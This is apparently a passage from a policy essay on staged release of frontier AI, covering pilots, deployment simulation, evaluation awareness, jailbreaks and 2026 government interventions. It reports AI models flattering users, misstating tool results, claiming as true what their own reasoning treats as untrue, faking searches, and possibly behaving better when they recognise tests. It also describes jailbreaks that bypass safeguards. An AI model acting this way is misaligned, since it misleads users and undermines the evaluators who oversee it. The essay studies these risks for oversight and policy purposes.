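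The preview had lasted nine weeks, less than the 90 days the software industry usually allows for fixing a newly reported flaw, so many defenders were still working through their findings. Whether the public release was too early depends mainly on how well the safeguards work, and the count of software flaws in the May update is no evidence of that.

The public also received a newer model than the one the first partners had used. In the system card for the June release, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5, and by extension Fable 5, resisted malicious attacks during autonomous tasks about as well as Mythos Preview and another recent Claude model. Direct comparisons like this are necessary because the partners used only the earlier version in April and May.

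### How a flattering GPT-4o update passed its tests

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a widely used model in ChatGPT, and made it markedly more *sycophantic*, meaning it tried too hard to please. It flattered users, encouraged their anger, supported impulsive decisions and reinforced negative emotions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed the company's review.

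OpenAI ran automated tests of the updated model's ability and behaviour, asked experienced staff to talk to it, and tested it for safety risks. It then ran an A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new version so the company could compare it with the old one. The automated tests generally looked good, and users in the trial seemed to like the update.

Some of the expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the numbers were favourable. OpenAI launched the update because of the positive signals from users, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

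| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | OpenAI begins releasing the update |
| Friday 25 April | The release is complete |
| Sunday 27 April | OpenAI concludes that the behaviour is unacceptable and changes the model's standing instructions overnight |
| Monday 28 April | OpenAI begins to restore the previous version, which takes about 24 hours |

A larger trial would probably not have helped. The model's sycophancy was common, so even a small sample of conversations should have contained many examples. OpenAI judged the trial by measures such as thumbs-up ratings, users' preferences and patterns of use, and a sycophantic model can do well on all of these because people often like flattery. Thumbs-up ratings were a surrogate outcome, like blood pressure in a drug trial, and they improved even though the model's behavior got worse.

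OpenAI trains its models partly by rewarding responses that score well on several measures. For this update, it added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it believes weakened the main reward that had kept sycophancy in check. OpenAI then used the same kind of ratings to judge the update in the trial. A developer should test a model with at least some measures that were not used to train it.

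OpenAI had no dedicated test for sycophancy before release, even though its staff had discussed the risk for some time. The safety tests that could block a launch focused mostly on malicious users. Tests for problems such as deception mainly tracked progress, and a poor result would not necessarily have stopped a release. The company had also tested many of the changes separately, and each looked beneficial, but together they may have caused the sycophancy.

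OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy, treat behaviour problems as possible reasons to block a launch, and give more weight to expert testers. It also planned an early trial for users who want to give direct feedback. Their feedback should be more informative than ratings alone, though volunteers may differ from people who turn to ChatGPT in distress.

The quick reversal limited the harm, but the release was hardly gradual. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, puts ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week. If OpenAI had limited the update to 1% of them for the first few days, it would have reached about 5 million weekly users instead of up to 500 million. A group that size would still have been enough to reveal the fault, provided someone examined the conversations as well as the ratings.

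### Replaying old conversations with a new model

A developer can learn something about a release without exposing anyone to it. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tested a way to estimate how often a new OpenAI model would misbehave in ordinary use. Their method, *deployment simulation*, works as follows:

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model. Keep each one up to a message from the user and remove everything after it.
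2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the replies automatically for new kinds of misbehaviour.
4. Use another AI model to label each reply for every known kind of misbehaviour. The share of replies with a given label is the forecast.
5. After release, apply the same labels to real conversations and compare the results.

The researchers analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026, after removing identifying information. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven involved harmful content, such as harassment or help with violent crime, and nine involved misleading or otherwise unwanted conduct, such as claiming to have finished a task. The sample left out business customers, programming tools and conversations with attached files, so the results apply best to ordinary chat.

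#### How good the forecasts were

OpenAI already tested new models with *challenging prompts*, which are difficult requests from real conversations where earlier models had misbehaved. These prompts covered nine of the 20 categories. In those nine, across three changes of model, the real rate of misbehaviour rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. Simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them (92%), compared with 7 (54%) for the challenging prompts, which is little better than chance.

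Part of the gap between simulation and the challenging prompts comes from extremist content, which accounted for three of the challenging prompts' six misses. No model had failed any of the prompts in that category, so the test predicted no change, which the researchers counted as a miss. Without these three cases, simulation was right in 9 of 10 and the challenging prompts in 7 of 10. The misses still matter because a test that every model passes can't predict a rise in the real rate. With one release, extremist content became about 18 times as common in real conversations, though it remained very rare.

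Simulation can also forecast the rate itself. The table gives five examples, in cases per 100,000 replies, from GPT-5.4, the newest model in the comparison.

| Misbehaviour | Previous model | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 after release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing the results of a tool | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45 | 23 | 18 |
| Hateful content | 18 | 25 | 39 |
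| Presenting as true what its own reasoning treats as untrue | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Using a web browser as a calculator while appearing to search | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |

The forecast for misused tools was very accurate. From it, OpenAI would have known that the problem was about to become three times as common. The forecast in the last row was 21 times too low. A developer relying on it would have expected the problem almost to disappear, when in fact it became more common.

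Across all 20 categories, the simulated forecasts were no better than assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as the previous model. They were more accurate in 11 categories, but their average score was slightly worse. They did better in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate of misbehavior changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in only 3 of the 9 where it changed less. However, a developer doesn't know before release which rates will change.

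The timing of the forecasts also weakens the evidence. The researchers registered their first predictions for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026, before its release. They improved the method and registered new predictions on 20 April, after the release but before looking at the results. The March predictions did not clearly beat either the previous model's rates or the challenging prompts. Simulation did better than the challenging prompts in the final figures, but those figures include a correction that the researchers made after seeing the results, so they don't treat that comparison as confirmation.

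#### Where the errors came from

To find the source of the errors, the researchers used GPT-5.4 to replay its own conversations with users. The model and the users' messages matched real use, so any remaining difference had to come from how the researchers ran the simulation. Flaws in the simulation accounted for most of the largest errors. If it had copied real conditions perfectly, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold instead of 21-fold.

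That makes the method look fixable for ordinary conversations, but tool use is harder to handle. An AI agent may read files, send messages or change a database, and each result affects what it does next. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm the developer wants to predict, so the researchers had another AI model imitate the tools' responses, using about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees had worked with a coding agent.

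They then showed an AI judge pairs of sessions, one real and one simulated, and asked it to pick the real one. At first, it chose the simulated one only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, almost the 50% expected from guessing, when the imitator could consult the original session, the relevant code, a record of past tool responses and read-only network services. A simulation that looks real may still miss the worst behaviour. Anthropic's 24-hour review of Mythos Preview also replayed real requests to coding agents, but it did not find the faults that later appeared in long sessions.

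#### New and rare failures

Replaying conversations can reveal misbehaviour that nobody had thought to test for. The habit of using a browser as a calculator first appeared with GPT-5.1. The researchers later ran their automated search on a simulation of that release, and it found the problem. The result is encouraging, but it covers only one fairly common fault that they already knew about.

Rare failures remain difficult to catch in simulation. If a catastrophic failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of 1 million has less than a 10% chance of including it, and a 95% chance would require about 30 million. A service handling 100 million conversations a day would have about ten such failures daily. The researchers suggest deliberately replaying more of the conversations likely to cause trouble, then correcting the estimate for that selection. This would not help if the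 failure depended on a new ability or tool absent from the old conversations.

People may also use a more capable model for different things. Rates of misbehaviour often varied more over time for the same model than between one model and the next. The researchers now think it may be better to replay only the most recent conversations.

Outsiders can use a weaker version of the method. The researchers replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, with each of three models. The estimates were wrong by an average factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 for estimates from recent private data. 64% of the time, the WildChat estimates also correctly predicted which of two models would do better. An independent tester could therefore use public data to check a developer's broad claims about chat, but would need better data to check a precise rate.

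### Models that recognise tests

Unlike a drug, an AI model may behave differently in a trial than in ordinary use. *Evaluation awareness*, a model's recognition that it is being tested, may change how it behaves. A model that took more care during tests would look safer than it was.

Williams and colleagues measured how easily GPT-5.2 could tell tests from real use by giving it complete transcripts of its own earlier work and asking it to label each one. It recognised between 98.9% and 100% of the transcripts in each group of conventional tests as tests. It gave the same label to only 5.38% of real conversations, and many of those seemed to involve users trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

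The clues were often obvious, such as exam-style questions or a request to save the answer in a file with a particular name. These figures measure how well the model recognises a test when asked. They don't show that it suspected a test while it was working, or that any suspicion changed what it did.

The researchers therefore also searched the model's written reasoning. Explicit mentions of being tested appeared in 1.2% and 26.8% of cases in two groups of tests designed to reveal deception or cheating, compared with 0.018% of real conversations. Reasoning about how someone might be grading or overseeing the model appeared in 62% and 76% of those tests, compared with 0.12% of real conversations. Such reasoning also seemed to influence the model's decisions more in these tests than in simulated conversations.

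Replayed conversations largely avoided the problem because they began with real users' messages. On all three measures, their rates were within 2.6 times those of real conversations. This is a stronger reason to use deployment simulation than its mixed record in forecasting rates.

A model's written reasoning can omit some of its thoughts, so Anthropic examined the internal activity of Mythos Preview. In about 29% of transcripts from its main set of behavioural tests, it found signs that the model was privately considering whether it was in a test. This figure is not comparable with OpenAI's 99%, which came from asking a model directly. Anthropic considered the 29% rate low enough that, together with its other evidence, it had a reasonably complete picture of the model's behaviour.

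Researchers can also try to suppress a model's recognition that it is being tested. During the 24-hour review, Anthropic ran some tests on a version of Mythos Preview whose internal activity it had altered to do this. If a model behaves worse after such a change, its ordinary test results are probably too favourable. Unchanged behaviour is reassuring, but the model may still have recognised the test to some degree. Monitoring real use avoids this difficulty, as long as the model can't tell when someone is watching.

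## Which lessons carry over to frontier AI

No single regime is a good model for the release of frontier AI, so it is better to compare one feature at a time. For example, copies of an AI model can all fail at once, like drones that run the same software, but drones have no users who try to trick them.

### Limiting what people use the model for

Robotaxi permits are the closest match for frontier AI because they limit a car to certain roads, speeds and weather. AI developers try to set similar limits by topic. In Fable 5, Anthropic uses *classifiers*, smaller AI systems that check each exchange and block requests that look like hacking. According to *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic deliberately set them to block many harmless requests too, so that a request that slips through will probably do no damage.

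The limits of a pilot are harder to check for frontier AI than for self-driving cars. An official can check on a map whether a car has entered a freeway, but a classifier has to infer a person's intent from text. For example, a request to find flaws in a program could come from its owner or from an attacker.

It is also hard to list in advance what people will do with a general-purpose model. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) points out that a model's abilities depend on the prompt, its connected tools and the surrounding software, and that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems. A regulator can still restrict a topic after an incident, much as California restricted Waymo's use of freeways, but it should expect some requests on that topic to get through and measure how many do.

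### Copies that fail together

Amazon's delivery drones are the best comparison for shared faults, since two of them hit the same crane within minutes. Every copy of an AI model has the same weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), so a request that makes one copy misbehave will probably make the others misbehave too. But Amazon can ground the drones near a crash, whereas copies of one model run in banks, hospitals and software companies at the same time.

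Shared faults also make a large pilot less informative than it looks. Suppose a pilot records a million conversations, 100 from each of 10,000 users, and the results of conversations with the same user have a correlation of 0.1. A standard adjustment divides the total by 1 + 99 × 0.1 = 10.9, which leaves the equivalent of about 92,000 independent conversations. If no failure occurs, the upper bound on the failure rate is one in 31,000 instead of one in 333,000. Adding new users would help much more than recording more conversations with the same ones.

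### Users who attack the system

Utah's prescribing pilot is the closest parallel to deliberate attacks on frontier AI, because outside testers found ways to manipulate Doctronic's AI. But that system can only renew drugs on a fixed list, which limits what an attacker can gain, while someone who gets past a frontier model's safeguards might get help with many kinds of crime.

The rule of three doesn't work when there are attackers, because they search for inputs that make the system fail and share what they find. A *jailbreak*, a technique for bypassing a model's safeguards, may be nearly impossible to discover but then work almost every time for anyone who copies it.

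Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that testers inside and outside the company attacked the model's safeguards for thousands of hours before launch without finding a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of dangerous abilities. Within three days of the launch, the US government had learned of a narrower jailbreak. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) reports that the company used over 700,000 hours of computing on specialised chips to search automatically for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. These figures measure effort, but it would be more useful to know how long skilled attackers needed for each success and what they gained from it.

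### How often the product changes

Robotaxi software is a better comparison for frontier AI than a drug, which remains the same molecule throughout its trials. R&D World (2026) cites a tracker that put the median gap between a leading AI company's frontier releases at 49 days in 2026, down from about 170 in 2023. At that rate, a company would release three new models during a six-month test like those in Britain's fintech sandbox.

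A new version of Waymo's software still only drives a car, whereas a new AI model may be able to do things its predecessor couldn't. Even a long record from the old model provides no evidence about those new abilities.

### Whether a release can be undone

Developers can withdraw a model hosted on their own servers faster than a drug company can recall a drug. Anthropic received the government's order at 5:21 pm on 12 June and announced the same day that it was disabling Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all customers. But withdrawal does not erase what users have already obtained, such as a working program for breaking into a network.

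Once a developer publishes a model's weights, as OpenAI did with GPT-2, it loses that control, according to Khawam (2026) in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*. In each of the other regimes, someone can withdraw permission. The FDA can halt a drug's sale, and the FAA can ground a drone. US regulators may also struggle to prevent publication, because, as Thorlin (2026) argues in *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, Supreme Court rulings have left the federal government a narrow path to regulating open-weight models.

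A model's good safety record on the developer's servers is weak evidence that publishing its weights would be safe, because people who download the model can remove its safeguards. A developer that plans to publish the weights should therefore test the model with its safeguards off.

### How the US government intervened in 2026

In June 2026 the US government showed that it could stop a developer's release.

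| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 June | President Trump signs an order on voluntary early access |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to selected partners |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department applies export controls, and Anthropic withdraws both models |
| 26 June | The government lets some US organisations use Mythos 5 again; OpenAI begins a limited preview of GPT-5.6 |
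| 30 June | The Commerce Department lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns to the public |
| 9 July | OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 generally |

Under the order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), the director of the National Security Agency uses a classified test of hacking ability to decide which models are "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release a covered model to other trusted partners, whom the government helps to choose. The 30 days are therefore counted back from a limited preview, which may come before the public launch. The order creates no power to require a licence.

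The Commerce Department used a separate power, export controls, against Anthropic. The controls barred foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from both models. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it blocked access for everyone.

The controls followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws. In one case, it also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested could write the same code. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official instead blamed the company's response to the problem and a loss of trust. Both explanations could be true. California's regulators likewise suspended Cruise partly over how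 it had described a crash.

Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it also blocks more harmless coding requests. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, tried both the old and the new safeguards. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick then wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" the model, as CyberScoop reported.

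OpenAI agreed to limit its release after two White House offices asked it to, according to Quartz (2026). About 20 companies took part in the preview, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). The Information reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the government was approving access "customer by customer". A White House official later denied in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that OpenAI had needed permission for the general release. That may be legally correct, but OpenAI had a strong reason to comply because it had just seen a rival lose its best product.

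The White House finalised its framework for testing AI models in August but had not published it a month later, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) found that outsiders still could not tell which models the framework covered. Officials also left out most open-source developers when they previewed it, according to Stan (2026) in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*. Large companies therefore know more about the rules than their smaller competitors.

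#### Whether pilot evidence played a part

Test results influenced these decisions, but there is no public sign that pilot evidence did. Anthropic's partners had used Mythos Preview for nine weeks before Fable 5 launched, yet neither of the company's statements on the export controls relies on their experience. The controls followed one report of a jailbreak, and Anthropic's account of how they were lifted is about tests of its safeguards.

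OpenAI said its preview would show whether legitimate users could do normal work with the new safeguards. Axios attributes the wider release to further CAISI testing and meetings with officials, and gives no results from the preview. Results from 20 companies could not have proved much. Even if all of them had used GPT-5.6 without a serious problem, up to 14% of similar companies could still have had one. Saif Khan, a former Biden administration adviser quoted by PYMNTS, called the government's process "almost vibes-based". His description is a little unfair to the CAISI testers, but nobody published a standard that either model had to meet.

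### The case for and against drug-style approval

Under approval regulation, a developer would have to satisfy a regulator before releasing a frontier model, as drug companies do. *Certified Safe* (2024) argues for taking this approach seriously but also lists reforms that governments should make before applying it. The case for approval is strongest where a release can't be undone, and where the company judging the risk would profit from going ahead. In *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, Olaizola Rosenblat (2026) argues that the June order set up much of the necessary machinery but should have made it mandatory. Anthropic also wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases, through a transparent legal process based on technical facts.

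Some critics object to the comparison with drug trials. A drug company tests one product against one disease and can measure whether patients improve, but a frontier model has no single use, so no trial could establish that it is safe in general. Supporters can reply that a regulator could examine only a few severe dangers, for which specialised tests exist. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Letter to White House Guidance on Oversight of AI Models* (2026) proposed reviewing hacking risks and chemical, biological, nuclear and similar risks, but only for developers whose spending exceeds a threshold.

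Other critics worry that restricting releases does harm. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warns that limits could slow American innovation and help Chinese competitors. OpenAI objects that restricted access keeps the best tools from cyber defenders and others. Any harm would depend on how long the restrictions last. The public lost access to Fable 5 for 19 days and waited 13 days for GPT-5.6, while drugs spend years in trials. But reviews lasting only days or weeks can find only some kinds of problems.

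The James Madison Institute also objects that officials could hold models back to extract political concessions. It prefers the voluntary testing that Anthropic and OpenAI have allowed since 2024. But even if a voluntary test reveals a danger, it cannot stop a company that disagrees with the result from releasing the model.

The government has already used informal powers, so the fear of abuse is a better argument for putting written limits on formal powers than for withholding them. Just Security argued that courts would quickly block mandatory licensing without a new law, but export controls and private requests had much the same effect as licensing. Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called the result involuntary preapproval. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* proposes a law that would let the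 president restrict a model temporarily, subject to public disclosure and court review.

Safety cases and monitoring after release are alternatives to a single decision before launch. A safety case suits a product that changes often, because the developer can update it for each version. Monitoring shows how real users behave. Anthropic, for example, keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to study and fix jailbreaks. But the company writes its own safety case, and monitoring often detects harm only after it has happened.

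Independent reviewers would help with the first of these problems. In *Strengthening EO 14409’s Approach to Frontier AI Through Independent Assessment*, Liu (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard for covered models and decides which models meet it. She proposes that federally funded research centres check the assessments, because they do not depend on AI developers for money.

The best approach seems to combine a short mandatory review of the few dangers that could be catastrophic, a safety case for everything else, and monitoring by someone with the power to narrow the release. Accelerated drug approval shows that provisional permission also needs a deadline for the missing evidence. For AI, provisional permission should also limit the number of users until that deadline.

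### A head start for defenders

A staged release can also give defenders a head start, as Project Glasswing did. Landolt and colleagues used their model of the race between attackers and defenders to estimate how long that head start should last. Each round of the model represents a week, and each side's chance of completing a step depends on its AI.

With Mythos Preview, an attacker has a 31% chance per week of finding a given flaw and then a 26% chance per week of turning it into a working attack. The expected time for both steps is about 7 weeks (1/0.31 + 1/0.26). A defender with the same model needs about 10 weeks to find the flaw and write, test and release a fix, which then takes another 9 weeks to reach every user. If the attacker has only the previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, the expected time rises to nearly 12 weeks, so the defender will usually release the fix first. These estimates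 assume the attacker doesn't work backwards from the published fix, but the full calculation includes that possibility.

In the main example, with two flaws, the best head start is 24 weeks, which reduces the frequency of attacks by about a fifth compared with immediate public release. When the estimates of AI ability were varied at random, some head start was the best choice in 80% to 95% of trials across the model upgrades studied.

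The case for some head start is much stronger than the case for 24 weeks. The best length falls to 12 weeks with one flaw, and it depends on a cost of delay that Landolt and colleagues had to assume. They also assumed that defenders can see how far attackers have got, and that attackers want to do as much damage as possible regardless of cost. The researchers say their result supports a strategy, not a precise duration.

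A 24-week head start is unlikely to last if rivals release frontier models about every seven weeks. The model also represents the defender as a single organisation, but a small hospital outside the preview depends on its suppliers to fix their software and on its own staff to install the fixes.

Giving trusted defenders early access to a model doesn't replace a pilot with ordinary users, but a developer can do both at once by offering the model in two forms, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5 and Fable 5.

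### A worked release plan

Suppose a developer wants to release an AI agent that runs on the developer's servers and can edit files, run code and send messages. The numbers below illustrate the method, and a real plan would need stricter ones if the possible harm were catastrophic.

The developer first writes down the claim it will test: *in ordinary use, with its safeguards on, the agent takes a seriously harmful action without permission in at most one session in 100,000.* It also defines "seriously harmful", for example as permanently deleting data, leaking confidential information or switching off monitoring. Before starting the first step, it replays old conversations with the new model.

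| Step | Users | New sessions | Minimum length | 95% upper bound if no serious event occurs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The developer's staff | 6,250 | 1 week | 1 in 2,100 |
| 2 | 200 volunteer organisations | 18,750 | 1 week | 1 in 6,250 |
| 3 | 25,000 randomly chosen customers | 75,000 | 2 weeks | 1 in 25,000 |
| 4 | 100,000 randomly chosen customers | 300,000 | 2 weeks | 1 in 100,000 |

Each step has three times as many sessions as all the earlier steps combined, as with the test cars under confidence bootstrapping. The bound for each step uses only that step's sessions, because staff and volunteers may use the agent differently from ordinary customers. In the last two steps, the developer counts three sessions per customer so that a few heavy users do not dominate the results.

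A large developer could probably collect 300,000 sessions in a day, so the plan sets minimum lengths to give delayed harm time to appear. The whole plan takes at least six weeks, slightly less than the typical gap between frontier releases.

The agent must be much safer than the claim requires to have a good chance of passing. If it caused a serious event in exactly one session in 100,000, it would have a 5% chance of completing step 4. At one in a million, it would have a 67% chance of completing all four steps.

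The developer fixes the stopping rules before the first step:

- One seriously harmful action stops the release and returns users to the previous model. After a fix, the developer starts again from step 1, with at most three attempts in total. Without a limit, it could keep trying until an unsafe agent passed by luck. Even with three attempts, an agent that had a 5% chance each time would have a 14% chance of passing.
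- The response to a jailbreak depends on its severity. Anthropic proposes four criteria: how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easily others can find it. A high score on the first two blocks the affected functions at once, while a low score allows a repair during normal service. If Anthropic's tests were right, Amazon's finding would have led to a repair instead of a shutdown.
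- An increase in flattery or false claims beyond a set rate also stops the release, whatever users' ratings show. GPT-4o's sycophantic update is the reason for this rule.

An independent assessor, such as one of the research centres Liu suggests, receives the session records with personal details removed. The assessor also plants 60 fake incidents to test the developer's monitoring. If the monitoring catches all 60, the upper bound on the share it misses is about 5%. If it catches only half of them, step 4 needs about 600,000 sessions instead of 300,000.

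The assessor reports serious events within 24 hours to a public authority that can pause the release. After each step, the public sees the number of sessions, the number and type of serious events, and the share of planted incidents that the monitoring caught. Details of unfixed flaws stay confidential. Managers responsible for selling the agent do not decide whether it moves to the next step.

A new underlying model requires starting again from step 1. New tools, longer unsupervised sessions, weaker safeguards or a very different group of users require a new pilot from step 3 that covers only the affected use. A stricter classifier needs a smaller test, mainly to see how much legitimate work it blocks. If the developer later wants to publish the weights, it needs to run a separate assessment with the safeguards off and meet a stricter standard, because it can't undo the release.
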